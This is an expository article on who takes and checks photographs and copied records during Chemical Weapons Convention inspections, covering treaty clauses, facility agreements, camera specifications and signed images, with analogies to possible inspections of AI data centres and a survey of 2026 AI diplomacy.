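# Photographs and copied records in chemical weapons inspections, and equivalent rules for AI facilities

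## How chemical weapons inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty, in force since 1997, that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a body in The Hague with 193 member states, administers the treaty and sends inspectors to check that members comply. Some inspectors visit military sites, but many visit ordinary commercial factories. Phosphorus trichloride, for instance, is a raw material for both pesticides and nerve agents, so a government that wanted nerve agents could hide part of the work in a pesticide plant.

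An inspector free to take photographs could leave a factory with many of its trade secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may therefore ask for a photograph, but someone from the inspected side takes it. Inspectors at an AI facility would face the same problem with screens and computer files.

### The people involved

The rules for conducting inspections are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex). Part II applies to all inspections unless a later part sets a different rule for a particular type.

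The OPCW's Director-General orders each inspection, and full-time staff inspectors carry it out. A government may refuse individual inspectors in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection, it may not try to have a named member of the team removed.

The inspected state deals with the OPCW through its national authority, a government office that also escorts inspectors at private sites. The British office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It usually sends two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms. The escorts must ensure that inspectors get everything they legitimately need, while also protecting the company's confidential information and holding the inspectors to the limits of the treaty.

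In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts inspections of private plants. Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the leader of the American host team decides whether a request to see a building, item or record is reasonable. This is in tension with the Verification Annex, which lets inspectors choose which items to inspect and examine any records they consider relevant. A domestic regulation does not change the United States' obligations to the OPCW, but in practice the host team leader controls access at the site.

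An inspected company is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its duties come from national law. A British firm that denies inspectors sufficient access risks prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. An American firm may withhold consent, in which case the Bureau of Industry and Security seeks an administrative warrant from a court.

### A routine inspection, step by step

Member states send the OPCW yearly declarations of the plants that handle certain chemicals. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site to check the declaration against what is there. The first visit to a site with the more dangerous chemicals is called an "initial" inspection, but it works in nearly the same way. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules, roughly by how useful they are for weapons and how few other uses they have. A fourth group covers plants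 that produce large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, since their equipment could make more dangerous ones.

| Site | What makes it open to inspection | Notice to the state | Time limit for the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no civil use | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before the team enters the country (72 for a first visit) | None in the treaty |
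| Schedule 2: weapons chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals with large-scale commercial use | More than 200 tonnes produced a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plants | More than 200 tonnes produced a year | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours |

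The last column covers only inspection work, not the opening briefing or the writing of findings, which take additional time. The two sides can agree to extend the inspection. Inspectors could insist on working through the night, but in Britain they try to keep to the plant's normal hours.

An inspection of a British plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical begins with a notification to the national authority, which must acknowledge it within an hour. The notification names the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors, and the time and place of their arrival. British officials telephone the company as soon as they receive it. In the United States, officials have six hours to send the company written notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also notifies the company, and if the company has not consented within four hours of receiving that notification, BIS begins seeking a warrant.

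The team lands at a **point of entry**, an airport that the state has designated in advance, and hands over the inspection mandate, the Director-General's instructions for that visit. The mandate lists the site, the team members, the type and aims of the inspection, any special instructions, and a reference to the equipment the team may use. At a Schedule 2 plant, the aims are usually to check that the declaration is accurate, that the site is not making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited uses. Inspectors must "strictly observe" the mandate and do nothing beyond it. In practice, this is the escorts' main protection against searches for unrelated information, because they can check any request against a short written list of aims. State officials also check the team's equipment and may turn away items that do not match the approved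 description. The state must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

At the plant, company staff give the inspectors a briefing with maps and safety instructions. The treaty limits it to three hours, and the UK government considers one hour usually enough. The briefing is important because declarations do not describe manufacturing processes and the inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant. The company also provides a lockable room, which the inspectors seal whenever they leave it.

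A tour of the plant may follow, and then the physical inspection, on a plan that the inspectors discuss with the company and the escorts. A normal team has two to four inspectors, but it can grow to six if the inspection includes sampling and chemical analysis. They look at production units, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and sometimes the first aid room, where the stock of medicines can be a clue to what people on the site are handling. Inspectors may not operate the plant, so if they want to see a valve opened or a stock-take done, they ask site staff to do it. Site staff also take the samples and photographs while the inspectors watch.

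The inspectors then carry out the **records review**. For a Schedule 2 site they check the declarations for the three previous calendar years, and for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants only the last one. The main check is a mass balance, in which the opening stock plus everything the plant received or made must equal everything that went out, was used up or is still there. Suppose a plant began the year with 4 tonnes of a chemical, made 50 and bought 6. It must account for 60 tonnes. If its records show 41 tonnes consumed, 12 sold and 1 lost as waste, 6 tonnes should be in the tanks. If the stock-take shows only 2, the company has to explain where the other 4 went. The inspectors cross-check data from accounting software, invoices, delivery notes and production logs.

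Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team meets the national authority and the company to review its preliminary findings. These are written in a standard format and come with a list of the samples, copies and other material that the team proposes to take away. The company and its escorts can point out errors and ask for changes to protect sensitive business information. The team leader signs the document, and the state's representative countersigns only to show that the state has taken note of the contents. In Britain, officials then check that the inspectors' computer drives are blank and that no document leaves without the plant's full consent.

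The treaty gives the inspectors 10 days to write the **final report**, although British officials say it usually takes about two weeks. The state may add comments, and the report and any comments go to the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. Small mismatches, such as a wrong address or the wrong number of plants, are common and lead to a recommendation to correct the next declaration. More serious errors become an "issue requiring further attention". The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which the team may record when missing records make a mass balance impossible, even if the company has done nothing else wrong, or when the team could not see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production. The Director-General must then ask the state for clarification and, if the doubt remains, inform the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states.

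### Why inspectors need a record

The Director-General and the Executive Council evaluate inspection reports without having been at the plant. A report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations. If two inspectors remember a pipe differently, readers in The Hague can do little to determine who is right from the report alone. A photograph or copied page gives them something to check the inspectors' accounts against.

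Schedule 2 sites in Britain are inspected every three or four years, and OPCW inspectors serve terms of at most seven years, so an inspector might see a given plant twice. Since November 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors, which helps, but most of what one team learns still reaches the next only through the inspection file.

The company wants as little in that file as possible. Its recipes, yields and customers have nothing to do with chemical weapons but would be valuable to competitors. The treaty system addresses this concern partly through confidentiality classes for whatever the OPCW holds, and partly through managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see. The UK government lists the usual methods: clearing papers out of offices, covering equipment unrelated to the inspection, logging off computers, limiting how many inspectors enter a room,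 or letting them pick documents at random, which the company may then edit. It advises companies to use these methods sparingly because routine use arouses suspicion and leads to more questions. A company that covers something must still show by other means that it is complying.

A photograph or copied record has to be good enough for someone who wasn't at the inspection to rely on, without revealing so much that the plant's owner won't release it. For example, a wide shot of a control room might show whether a reactor was running but also reveal the temperature profile used to make a profitable product.

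### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections check what a state has declared about its plants. Any member state may also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, if it suspects a breach. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the point of entry. The team is larger than in a routine inspection and can work around the clock for up to 84 hours.

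No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested the treaty's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use. Governments have preferred ad hoc missions, which have taken OPCW teams to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. Britain and some other members have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW, but the paperwork for a real one was incomplete, as 51 states had still not designated a point of entry. Nobody has therefore tried the photograph rules in a real challenge inspection, where the two sides would trust each other least.

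A budget shortfall is now straining even routine work. In November, Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

### AI facilities and the agreements that might cover them

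An AI facility has no single equivalent of the plant gate. The data centre houses specialised chips and the power and cooling to run them. The cluster control system is the software that assigns computing jobs to those chips and records what ran, when and on how many. Staff write the code and decide what to train in the developer's offices, which may be in a different country from the chips. (When one member state runs a factory on another's territory, the CWC makes the state that runs it responsible for the inspection and requires the host to assist.) Four kinds of digital record could serve the same purpose as photographs and copied invoices at a chemical plant. A screenshot is a picture of what a screen displays at one moment. A file hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A log excerpt is a selected part of a computer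 system's running record of its own activity. A configuration snapshot is a copy of a system's settings at one moment.

As of early December 2026, none of the main international moves on AI comes close to giving foreign inspectors access to any of these places. The most watched talks are between the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue and the channel may well be useful, but neither involves visits to data centres.

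Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be hard to check even with inspectors, since the evidence would be inside command systems that no military shows to a rival. The wider politics are not encouraging either, as Trump rejects global AI regulation while Xi calls for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

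Other governments have called for more. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and for a possible international oversight body, though this call is not a treaty. Arguments for checking are easier to find among outside commentators. *AI needs trust*, published in September by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI arms control will fail without the means to check on commitments. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), argues that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

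## Who takes the photographs, and with what camera

The general rule on photographs is paragraph 48 in Part II of the Verification Annex. Representatives of the inspected state or of the site must take the photographs that inspectors request, and a camera that makes instant prints must be available. The inspection team decides whether each photograph matches its request, and if one does not, the representatives must take another. The team and the inspected state each keep one copy of every photograph.

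The paragraph leaves many questions unanswered, including whose camera is used and what happens to a rejected picture. Agreements for individual sites answer some of them, and the American versions also give the host a right that is not in the treaty.

### Paragraph 48, clause by clause

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors do not have to put a request for a photograph in writing, give a reason for it or keep to a maximum number. They must stay within the inspection mandate, as in everything they do. The treaty's rule on interviews protects the host better. The host may object that a question is irrelevant, and if the team leader insists on it, the team must submit the question in writing. Paragraph 48, on photographs, has no such procedure, so on paper a host would find it harder to resist a request for a photograph than an interview question.

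Either a government escort or a plant employee takes the photograph, and the inspectors cannot choose which. Paragraph 48 makes no exception for a host willing to let an inspector take it. A host that did so anyway would only be giving up a protection meant for itself, so an objection seems unlikely.

The sentence on instant prints requires only that the "capability" to make them be available. It does not specify who supplies the camera or require every photograph to be an instant one. A team could ask for some pictures on ordinary film, but it would then lose most of the benefit of the next clause, because it could not judge those pictures until a laboratory had developed them.

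Under that clause, the inspectors alone decide whether a photograph matches their request. Suppose they ask for a picture of a blanked-off pipe beside a reactor, and the plant engineer's photograph shows the pipe but leaves out the plate that seals it. The team can reject the photograph, and the engineer has to take another. The treaty sets no limit on the number of attempts.

The host has no matching right to approve the picture. If a photograph shows what the inspectors asked for, paragraph 48 does not allow the host to withhold it because it also shows something private. The host has to protect private information before the photograph is taken, by controlling what is in front of the lens. Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, it may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and under managed access it can cover them. It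 also chooses the angle and distance first, although the inspectors can require it to retake the photograph.

Paragraph 48 entitles only the inspection team and the inspected state to copies of the photographs. The company that owns the plant depends on its government, or on a site agreement, to get copies, even though the photographs show its own equipment.

Paragraph 51 of the treaty has a second, narrower rule on photographs. If inspectors are unsure what an object or building is for and the host's explanation does not settle it, they can require a photograph to clarify "its nature and function". If the doubt remains, they must tell headquarters immediately, and their report to the Director-General must include the unresolved question, the host's clarifications and a copy of any photographs taken. Ordinary photographs taken under paragraph 48 have no guaranteed place in the report.

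### The same division of labour for valves and samples

The treaty treats two other physical tasks in much the same way.

| Task | Who does it | May inspectors do it themselves? | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating plant equipment (paragraph 40) | The site's representative, "to the extent possible" | No | Nothing to keep |
| Taking samples (paragraphs 52–54) | Representatives of the state or site, with inspectors present | Yes, if the host agrees in advance | Part of each sample, or a duplicate |
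| Taking photographs (paragraph 48) | Representatives of the state or site | The treaty makes no provision for it | One copy of each picture |

The reasons for these rules differ. A stranger who opens the wrong valve can injure people or ruin a batch, so inspectors may never operate equipment, and the site must do so on request only to the extent possible. Sampling also carries some danger, but trained inspectors can do it safely, so they may take samples if this is agreed in advance. Taking a photograph is safe in most rooms, and there the host is concerned almost entirely with the information that leaves with the picture. The duty to photograph is still stricter on paper than the duty to operate equipment, because paragraph 48 lacks the words "to the extent possible".

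Samples also undergo checks that photographs do not. Inspectors may analyse a sample on the spot with their own approved equipment, and if it goes off-site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must test it. A host that drew the sample from the wrong tank in front of the inspectors would be taking a considerable risk. The treaty's only check on a photograph is that the inspectors compare the print with what it shows while they are still in front of it.

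### What national rules and site agreements add

National law can describe this arrangement loosely. Under the BIS regulations for American plants, the inspection team "may take photographs or conduct formal interviews". Read literally, this means the inspectors operate the camera themselves. The wording is probably shorthand, because the same regulations oblige BIS to ensure that every inspection adheres to the Convention, but it would mislead a plant manager who had read only the regulations.

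The details belong in a facility agreement between the OPCW and the inspected state, which sets the arrangements for one site. American officials draft one during the first inspection of a Schedule 1 facility and generally do so at Schedule 2 sites. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, they seek one only if the company asks. So at many commercial plants, paragraph 48 is the only international rule on the camera.

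The *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 2 Plant Sites* (1998), one of the templates adopted by the OPCW's member states, covers access, records and sampling, but has no section on photographs, and none of its 11 attachments deals with them. A government that wanted special terms for the camera at a particular plant would have to use other parts of the form. The attachment on inspection equipment has a table for restrictions on each item, with columns for the reason (the printed examples are safety and confidentiality) and for another way to meet the inspectors' needs. The attachment on confidentiality has a space for procedures on taking material off-site.

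The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Schedule 1 Facilities* (1998) has no photography section either. It does list "copies of photographs to be retained by the inspection team" among the contents of the preliminary findings, so its drafters clearly expected inspectors to ask for some. Omitting photography from these models does not help the host, because both provide that the Convention prevails over the agreement, and where an agreement has nothing on photographs, inspectors can rely on paragraph 48.

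The templates for military sites are more specific. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) requires one instant camera, which the inspection team brings, and two identical photographs taken one after the other, so that each side gets an original print. The OPCW model for former weapons production facilities has the same rule. Both let the host object to a camera that would break safety or fire regulations because of the chemicals stored nearby. The host must then, if possible, provide photographic equipment that meets the regulations, so the evidence may come from the host's own camera. Both models also include an attachment for agreed photography procedures, which is blank except for its heading.

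A completed version exists for an unusual site. Japan abandoned chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and the two governments destroy them in mobile units, the first of them in Nanjing. The OPCW's *Arrangement for the Destruction at the Abandoned Chemical Weapons Mobile Destruction Facility* (2010) sets out the photography procedure step by step:

1. The inspection team supplies one certified camera.
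2. An inspector frames and focuses the picture.
3. Chinese and Japanese representatives look at the frame to ensure that it includes only the requested object.
4. Once everyone has settled on the frame, those representatives take three photographs.
5. The inspectors and the two governments each check that the pictures meet the purpose of the request and are identical. If the pictures fail, the parties destroy them and start again.
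6. Each of the three keeps a copy, which an inspector and the host representatives have signed and dated, with a short description on the back.

The inspector can compose the photograph and the host can press the button. The decision approving this arrangement expressly avoids setting a precedent, but the method is good because the host checks the shot before it is taken, when a problem can be fixed by moving the camera slightly and no unwanted picture exists yet.

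The American government's drafts favour the host more. Under the *Schedule 2 Model Facility Agreement* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspection team still decides whether a photograph conforms to its request, but the host, after consulting the plant, also has a right to determine that the contents "conform to the stated purpose of the photographs". If a photograph does not satisfy both sides, the host destroys it in front of the inspectors. The site's draft for Schedule 1 facilities has the same clause.

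This is close to the right of approval that paragraph 48 leaves out. It also adds a requirement that inspectors have a "stated purpose" for each picture. The drafts cite the Confidentiality Annex as their authority, and as with the OPCW models, the Convention prevails over them in a conflict. Whether there is a conflict depends on how the host uses the clause. If an escort rejects a picture of a pipe because a recipe sheet is visible behind it, then has the sheet covered and the picture retaken, the inspectors still get their picture. An escort who rejected every picture of the pipe would be claiming a veto that paragraph 48 does not give.

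| Agreement | Whose camera | Photographs per request | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW models, Schedule 1 and 2 sites | Not specified | Not specified | The team, under paragraph 48 |
| OPCW models, weapons destruction and production sites | The team's instant camera | Two | The team, under paragraph 48 |
| US models, Schedule 1 and 2 sites | An instant camera from the team or the host | Identical pictures in sequence, number not given | The team against its request, the host against the stated purpose |
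| Mobile destruction units in China | The team's certified camera | Three | The team and both governments |

The American drafts also contain sensible rules for handling cameras and photographs. The team's cameras stay in its workroom or equipment store unless an inspector is carrying one for a specific task. Nobody may bring a personal camera to the plant, which today would presumably rule out most telephones. Each copy of a photograph carries signatures, a date, a confidentiality class, the place and subject, and an identification number that is the same on every copy. The plant can have a copy if it asks.

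### Where the rule came from, and what other treaties do

The closest precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Its inspection protocol let inspectors bring cameras, but only the inspected side's escorts could use them, taking photographs at the inspectors' request. The cameras had to produce duplicate instant prints, one for each government. The protocol also provided for photographing an object or building when questions about it remained unresolved, in wording very similar to paragraph 51.

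Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, four years after the INF inspections began, and the overlap in wording suggests they probably used the INF protocol as a model. Paragraph 48 drops the protocol's requirement that the camera belong to the inspectors, and it adds a sentence that lets the inspection team decide whether photographs conform to its request. Under the INF treaty, two governments inspected each other, so each had a reason to be reasonable about photographs. OPCW inspectors visit states that will never inspect anyone, so a written right to a repeat photograph may have seemed more necessary.

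New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, also had the escorts take the photographs. The photographs mainly documented objects or buildings that the two sides could not agree about.

Other agreements let inspectors take the photographs themselves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, provides for inspections to look for signs of an underground explosion. Its protocol lists video and multispectral imaging among the inspection techniques, and the team may use video cameras and hand-held still cameras on a flight over the area. The host can protect secrets through measures such as shrouding sensitive equipment. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, a set of military transparency rules for European, North American and Central Asian states, inspection teams may use their own photo and video cameras after showing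 them to the host.

Who takes the photographs seems to depend on the setting. A test-ban inspector may have to search hundreds of square kilometres for a crater or disturbed ground, and a Vienna Document team drives around a military area from which the host has already excluded its sensitive points. Neither could work practically if an escort had to take every picture. In a chemical plant or a missile base, sensitive items are often within a metre of what the inspectors are allowed to see, which is probably why an escort takes the pictures there.

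### Why instant prints mattered

In 1992 most photographs were taken on film, which a laboratory had to develop before anyone could see the pictures. An inspection of a Schedule 3 plant lasts 24 hours. If the team had carried exposed film back to The Hague, the inspectors would have discovered a blurred or badly framed picture too late to ask for another. The host would have worried that the film showed more than it had intended, and would have had no way to check.

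An instant print developed within a minute or so, so the inspectors could compare it with the pipe in front of them and the escort could see exactly what was leaving the plant. Ordinary instant film also leaves no negative that someone could later use to make more copies. Two exposures gave each side an original that both could sign. If one side later produced an altered picture, the other could produce its own signed print.

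Taking two pictures in succession never produced quite identical copies, because the camera moved slightly and a gauge could change between exposures. Instant film was also expensive and usually came in packs of ten, enough for five requests at two exposures each. That probably discouraged casual photography, which would have suited the plant operators.

### The cameras on the approved list

Inspectors may bring only types of equipment that the OPCW's member states have approved. The first list dates from May 1997. In October 2008 the Executive Council revised the specifications for the instant camera to allow digital models (OPCW, 2008). In February of that year, Polaroid had announced that it would stop making instant film, which probably explains the timing.

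The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) contains the current specification, which is for an "instant camera (film or digital imaging)". The camera, its case and any printer must weigh less than 5 kg together, and an inspector in full chemical protective clothing must be able to operate it. It needs automatic focus with a manual override, a flash, a lens for close-ups at 30 cm, and a system for labelling pictures with the date and time. The viewfinder must show the picture that will result. This matters under a procedure like the Chinese one, where the host approves the frame, because the approval would be worthless if the camera then recorded a wider view.

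A digital model must also meet these conditions:

- It has a resolution of at least 5 megapixels and at least 512 megabytes of storage.
- It stores its files on a separate, removable medium, and no data of any kind stays in the camera once someone takes the medium out.
- It saves pictures in a common format such as JPEG or TIFF.
- It comes with a colour printer.

The printer allows a digital camera to satisfy paragraph 48 because inspectors and escorts can still look at a paper print on the spot and sign it. The ban on leftover data also lets the host check the camera on its way out and know that no pictures remain inside, as with instant film.

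The list also includes a 35-millimetre film camera and a portable camcorder, which are available if the two sides want sharper pictures or video. The film camera cannot replace the instant camera because it cannot produce a print on site. The two OPCW models for weapons sites also give inspectors the right to a photographic record of the seals and tags they attach, so that a later team can check whether a seal is the same one and in the same condition.

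### How the host checks the camera

A host has several opportunities to examine the camera before anyone uses it. When the OPCW buys a new model, it announces the purchase and invites governments to examine it. In the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2008), the Director-General planned to start using new items 30 days after the notice. An OPCW table of equipment models (2016) shows a similar interval for a satellite navigation receiver, which the OPCW announced on 9 December 2013 and could use from 9 January 2014. The member states adopted the approved list on the understanding that a government denied a chance to examine an item may refuse to allow it on its territory.

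According to guidance from India's national authority, NACWC, the notification sent to the host before an inspection lists the approved equipment that the team is carrying. The treaty itself does not require the notification to include this list.

Members of the inspection team are present when host state officials check the equipment at the point of entry. The OPCW must attach documents and devices that authenticate each item as designated and approved, and officials may turn away a camera that arrives without them. Otherwise, the host state may not restrict approved equipment that the OPCW considers necessary. Officials may also check equipment when it leaves the country, to confirm that the camera is the same one the team brought in.

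Inspectors can bring their own camera into a country without having the right to take photographs with it. The OPCW's *The Use of Approved Equipment During On-Site Inspections* gives teams a general right to use their approved equipment, subject to the part of the Verification Annex that contains paragraph 48. Inspectors may measure a tank with their own tape measure and carry their own camera to it, but they then have to hand the camera to someone else to take the photograph.

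If the host supplies the camera, the inspectors need to check it. Under the 1998 OPCW model for Schedule 2 sites, they may first confirm that host equipment performs like the approved kind. This worked well enough for film, because an inspector could test a host's instant camera by taking a picture and looking at it. A digital camera runs software, and a few test pictures would not reveal a program that alters only some pictures.

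The approved list deals with this problem for computers. The software and hardware of an inspector's notebook computer should be easy to compare with verified originals, and its removable drive must hold encrypted data. The specification for digital cameras has neither provision and does not mention signing images. It also does not prohibit radio transmission, although a satellite navigation receiver on the same list must be "incapable of emitting signals". This was a small omission in 2008, but many cameras now connect to wireless networks, and a host would want that function disabled.

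### What a digital camera loses

In the simplest case, the team brings an approved digital camera and an escort takes the picture. The on-the-spot check stays the same. The escort prints the picture, the inspectors compare it with the object, and both sides sign. Both sides also get identical prints from one file, which two exposures on instant film could not give them.

With instant film, the print was the only original. A digital picture also exists as an unsigned file on a memory card, and that file can be copied any number of times without loss. If the file and the signed print differed, the print would be the better evidence. The safest practice is probably to treat the signed print as the agreed record and the file as a convenience copy.

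Files are also harder to destroy than prints. Both the American drafts and the Chinese arrangement require rejected photographs to be destroyed, and a print can simply be cut up with scissors. Deleting a picture from a memory card usually removes only the entry that points to it, and ordinary recovery software can often restore the picture. A host concerned about a rejected photograph would need to keep or destroy the card and have the accepted pictures copied to a clean one.

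A file may also contain more than the escort noticed when approving it. A 5-megapixel picture is about 2,560 pixels wide. If a control panel one metre across fills the width of the picture, each pixel covers about 0.4 mm, and lettering 4 mm high is around ten pixels tall. That lettering can be read on a computer screen, even if it is too small to make out on a pocket-sized print. The OPCW's specification sets a minimum resolution but no maximum, and cameras today often have five or more times as many pixels. An escort should look at the file at full size before releasing it, which takes longer than glancing at a print.

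A host-owned digital camera is worse for the inspectors, because the host then controls what happens to the image between the lens and the printer. The loss is modest for large objects, since an inspector standing beside a reactor will notice if the print shows a different one. The risk is greater for details that nobody can check by eye at the time, such as a serial number high on a vessel or a dial behind a safety barrier, and these are also the details for which a photograph is most useful. An inspector who can read the number with binoculars (also on the approved list) should write it down before looking at the print.

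The time label has the same weakness. Inspectors can set the clock themselves on a camera in the OPCW's custody, but on the host's camera they need to compare the clock with their own watches and note any difference.

### Signed images

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has a harder version of this problem. It leaves cameras running in nuclear plants, for instance above spent fuel ponds, and its inspectors may not return for months. The plant's operator has unsupervised access to the room in the meantime, so the IAEA uses cameras that digitally sign their pictures.

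When such a camera takes a picture, it computes a hash of the image file and combines it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can compute the hash again and test the signature against it. The test fails if even one pixel has changed. A forger would need the private key to make a valid signature for a new picture, so the camera sits in a housing that shows signs of any attempt to open it.

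A signature establishes that a particular device produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was genuine. If an operator placed a photograph of a full pond in front of the camera, the resulting image would still be correctly signed. The IAEA relies on other measures to guard against this, including seals and the inspectors' own counts of the material.

OPCW inspectors are in the room when an escort takes a photograph, so they do not need a signature to authenticate most pictures. A signature would help later, when officials in The Hague or another government ask whether a file is the one the two sides agreed on. They could confirm this only with a digital signature or a hash that both sides wrote down at the time, because a signature on a print authenticates only the print.

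Some OPCW evidence does resemble the IAEA's. Under the 2000 OPCW model for continuously operating weapons destruction plants, the organisation can install its own monitoring instruments, with the host's agreement, and protect them with tamper-proof seals or boxes. The OPCW relies more on trust for the mobile units in China, where facility staff control all the closed-circuit cameras and inspectors who were absent can watch recordings of the destruction afterwards. The OPCW attachment that describes these cameras does not require anyone to seal them or sign the recordings. If the OPCW sends no inspectors for an operation, it reviews the facility's records, including video and photographs of the munitions before and after destruction. The case for signed images is strongest here, because nobody from the OPCW has seen the munitions.

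Signing works only if the person with the camera cannot extract the key. In 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft extracted the secret keys from several Canon cameras sold with an image verification feature and used them to forge pictures that passed Canon's check. ElcomSoft had the cameras in hand and plenty of time. A host that owned the camera would have the same advantages, so the camera's signature would be no better than the host's own assurance that the picture was real.

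If the camera belongs to the inspectors instead, the OPCW would hold the signing key, and a government accused on the basis of a photograph could claim that the organisation had signed a fake. The remedy is for both sides to sign, as in the Chinese arrangement, where an inspector and the host's representatives all sign the same paper print. Each side could sign the accepted file with its own key before the team leaves the room. Neither could then pass off a different picture as the agreed one, and the camera would not need to be especially secure.

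## Disputes over a photograph

Inspectors and hosts can disagree about a photograph in three ways. The inspectors may find that it does not show what they asked for, or the host may object that its subject is irrelevant to the inspection or secret. An escort who wants to protect something will probably try more than one of these arguments, but different provisions govern them, and the host's position is much stronger in some disputes than in others.

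| Dispute | Who decides | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The picture does not show what the inspectors asked for (conformity) | The inspection team | Verification Annex, Part II, paragraph 48 |
| The host says the subject is irrelevant | The inspection team, within its mandate and after consulting the host | Verification Annex, Part II, paragraphs 39 and 45; OPCW Policy on Confidentiality, Part VI, paragraph 11.7 |
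| The host says the subject is secret | The host decides what to cover, and the inspectors judge whether its other evidence is enough | Confidentiality Annex, paragraphs 13 and 14; Verification Annex, Part X, paragraphs 46 to 50 |

In a hypothetical example, a plant uses a Schedule 2 chemical in a declared reactor. A control panel beside the reactor has labels, gauges and a screen that displays a recipe. The recipe would be useful to a competitor, so the company covers the panel with a sheet before the inspectors arrive. An inspector then asks for a photograph of the panel.

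### The picture does not match the request

Under paragraph 48, the inspection team decides whether a photograph matches its request, and if it doesn't, the escort has to take another. If the escort photographs a panel with a sheet still over it, for example, the team would surely reject the picture.

Whether a photograph satisfies a request depends partly on how the inspector worded the request. If the inspector asked for "the equipment to the left of the reactor", a photograph of a sheet covering a panel arguably conforms, and the inspector has to ask again for the front of the panel with its labels readable. Asking again takes only a minute, but the wording matters if the two sides later argue about who was being difficult. A team that expects trouble would therefore be wise to write its requests down.

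Conformity depends only on whether the photograph matches the request. The team can reject a photograph that is blurred or badly framed, or one in which a sheet hides the subject, but paragraph 48 does not allow the team to remove the sheet. If the escort takes the same picture again, the two sides are arguing about relevance or secrecy rather than conformity.

### The host says the subject is irrelevant

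Paragraph 48 does not help a host who objects to the subject of a photograph. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, an American government commentary, notes that "there are no limits on what can be photographed". The limits come from other provisions, so a host that objects has to argue from the inspectors' mandate. Inspectors may not go beyond that mandate, and under the Confidentiality Annex they may request only the information they need to fulfil it. They also may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance.

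The panel would find that argument weak. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text of the treaty, lists control equipment associated with the reaction vessels and feed lines among the areas that inspectors may inspect at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites.

The host would have a better case if the panel controlled a different reactor that made an unrelated dye. Routine inspections focus on the declared plants, and to see other parts of a Schedule 2 site, inspectors have to rely on their right to have ambiguities cleared up. But they cannot tell which reactor a covered panel controls, so the escort would have to show them, perhaps by uncovering the label or tracing the wiring on the plant's instrument diagram.

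No neutral person at the site settles disputes over relevance. For interviews, which the state's representatives attend, paragraph 46 at least requires the team to put a contested question in writing. The question then goes to the government instead of the employee, and the government can consult the company and choose its words before replying. If the government still refuses to answer, the inspectors may record the refusal and any explanation in the part of their report on cooperation.

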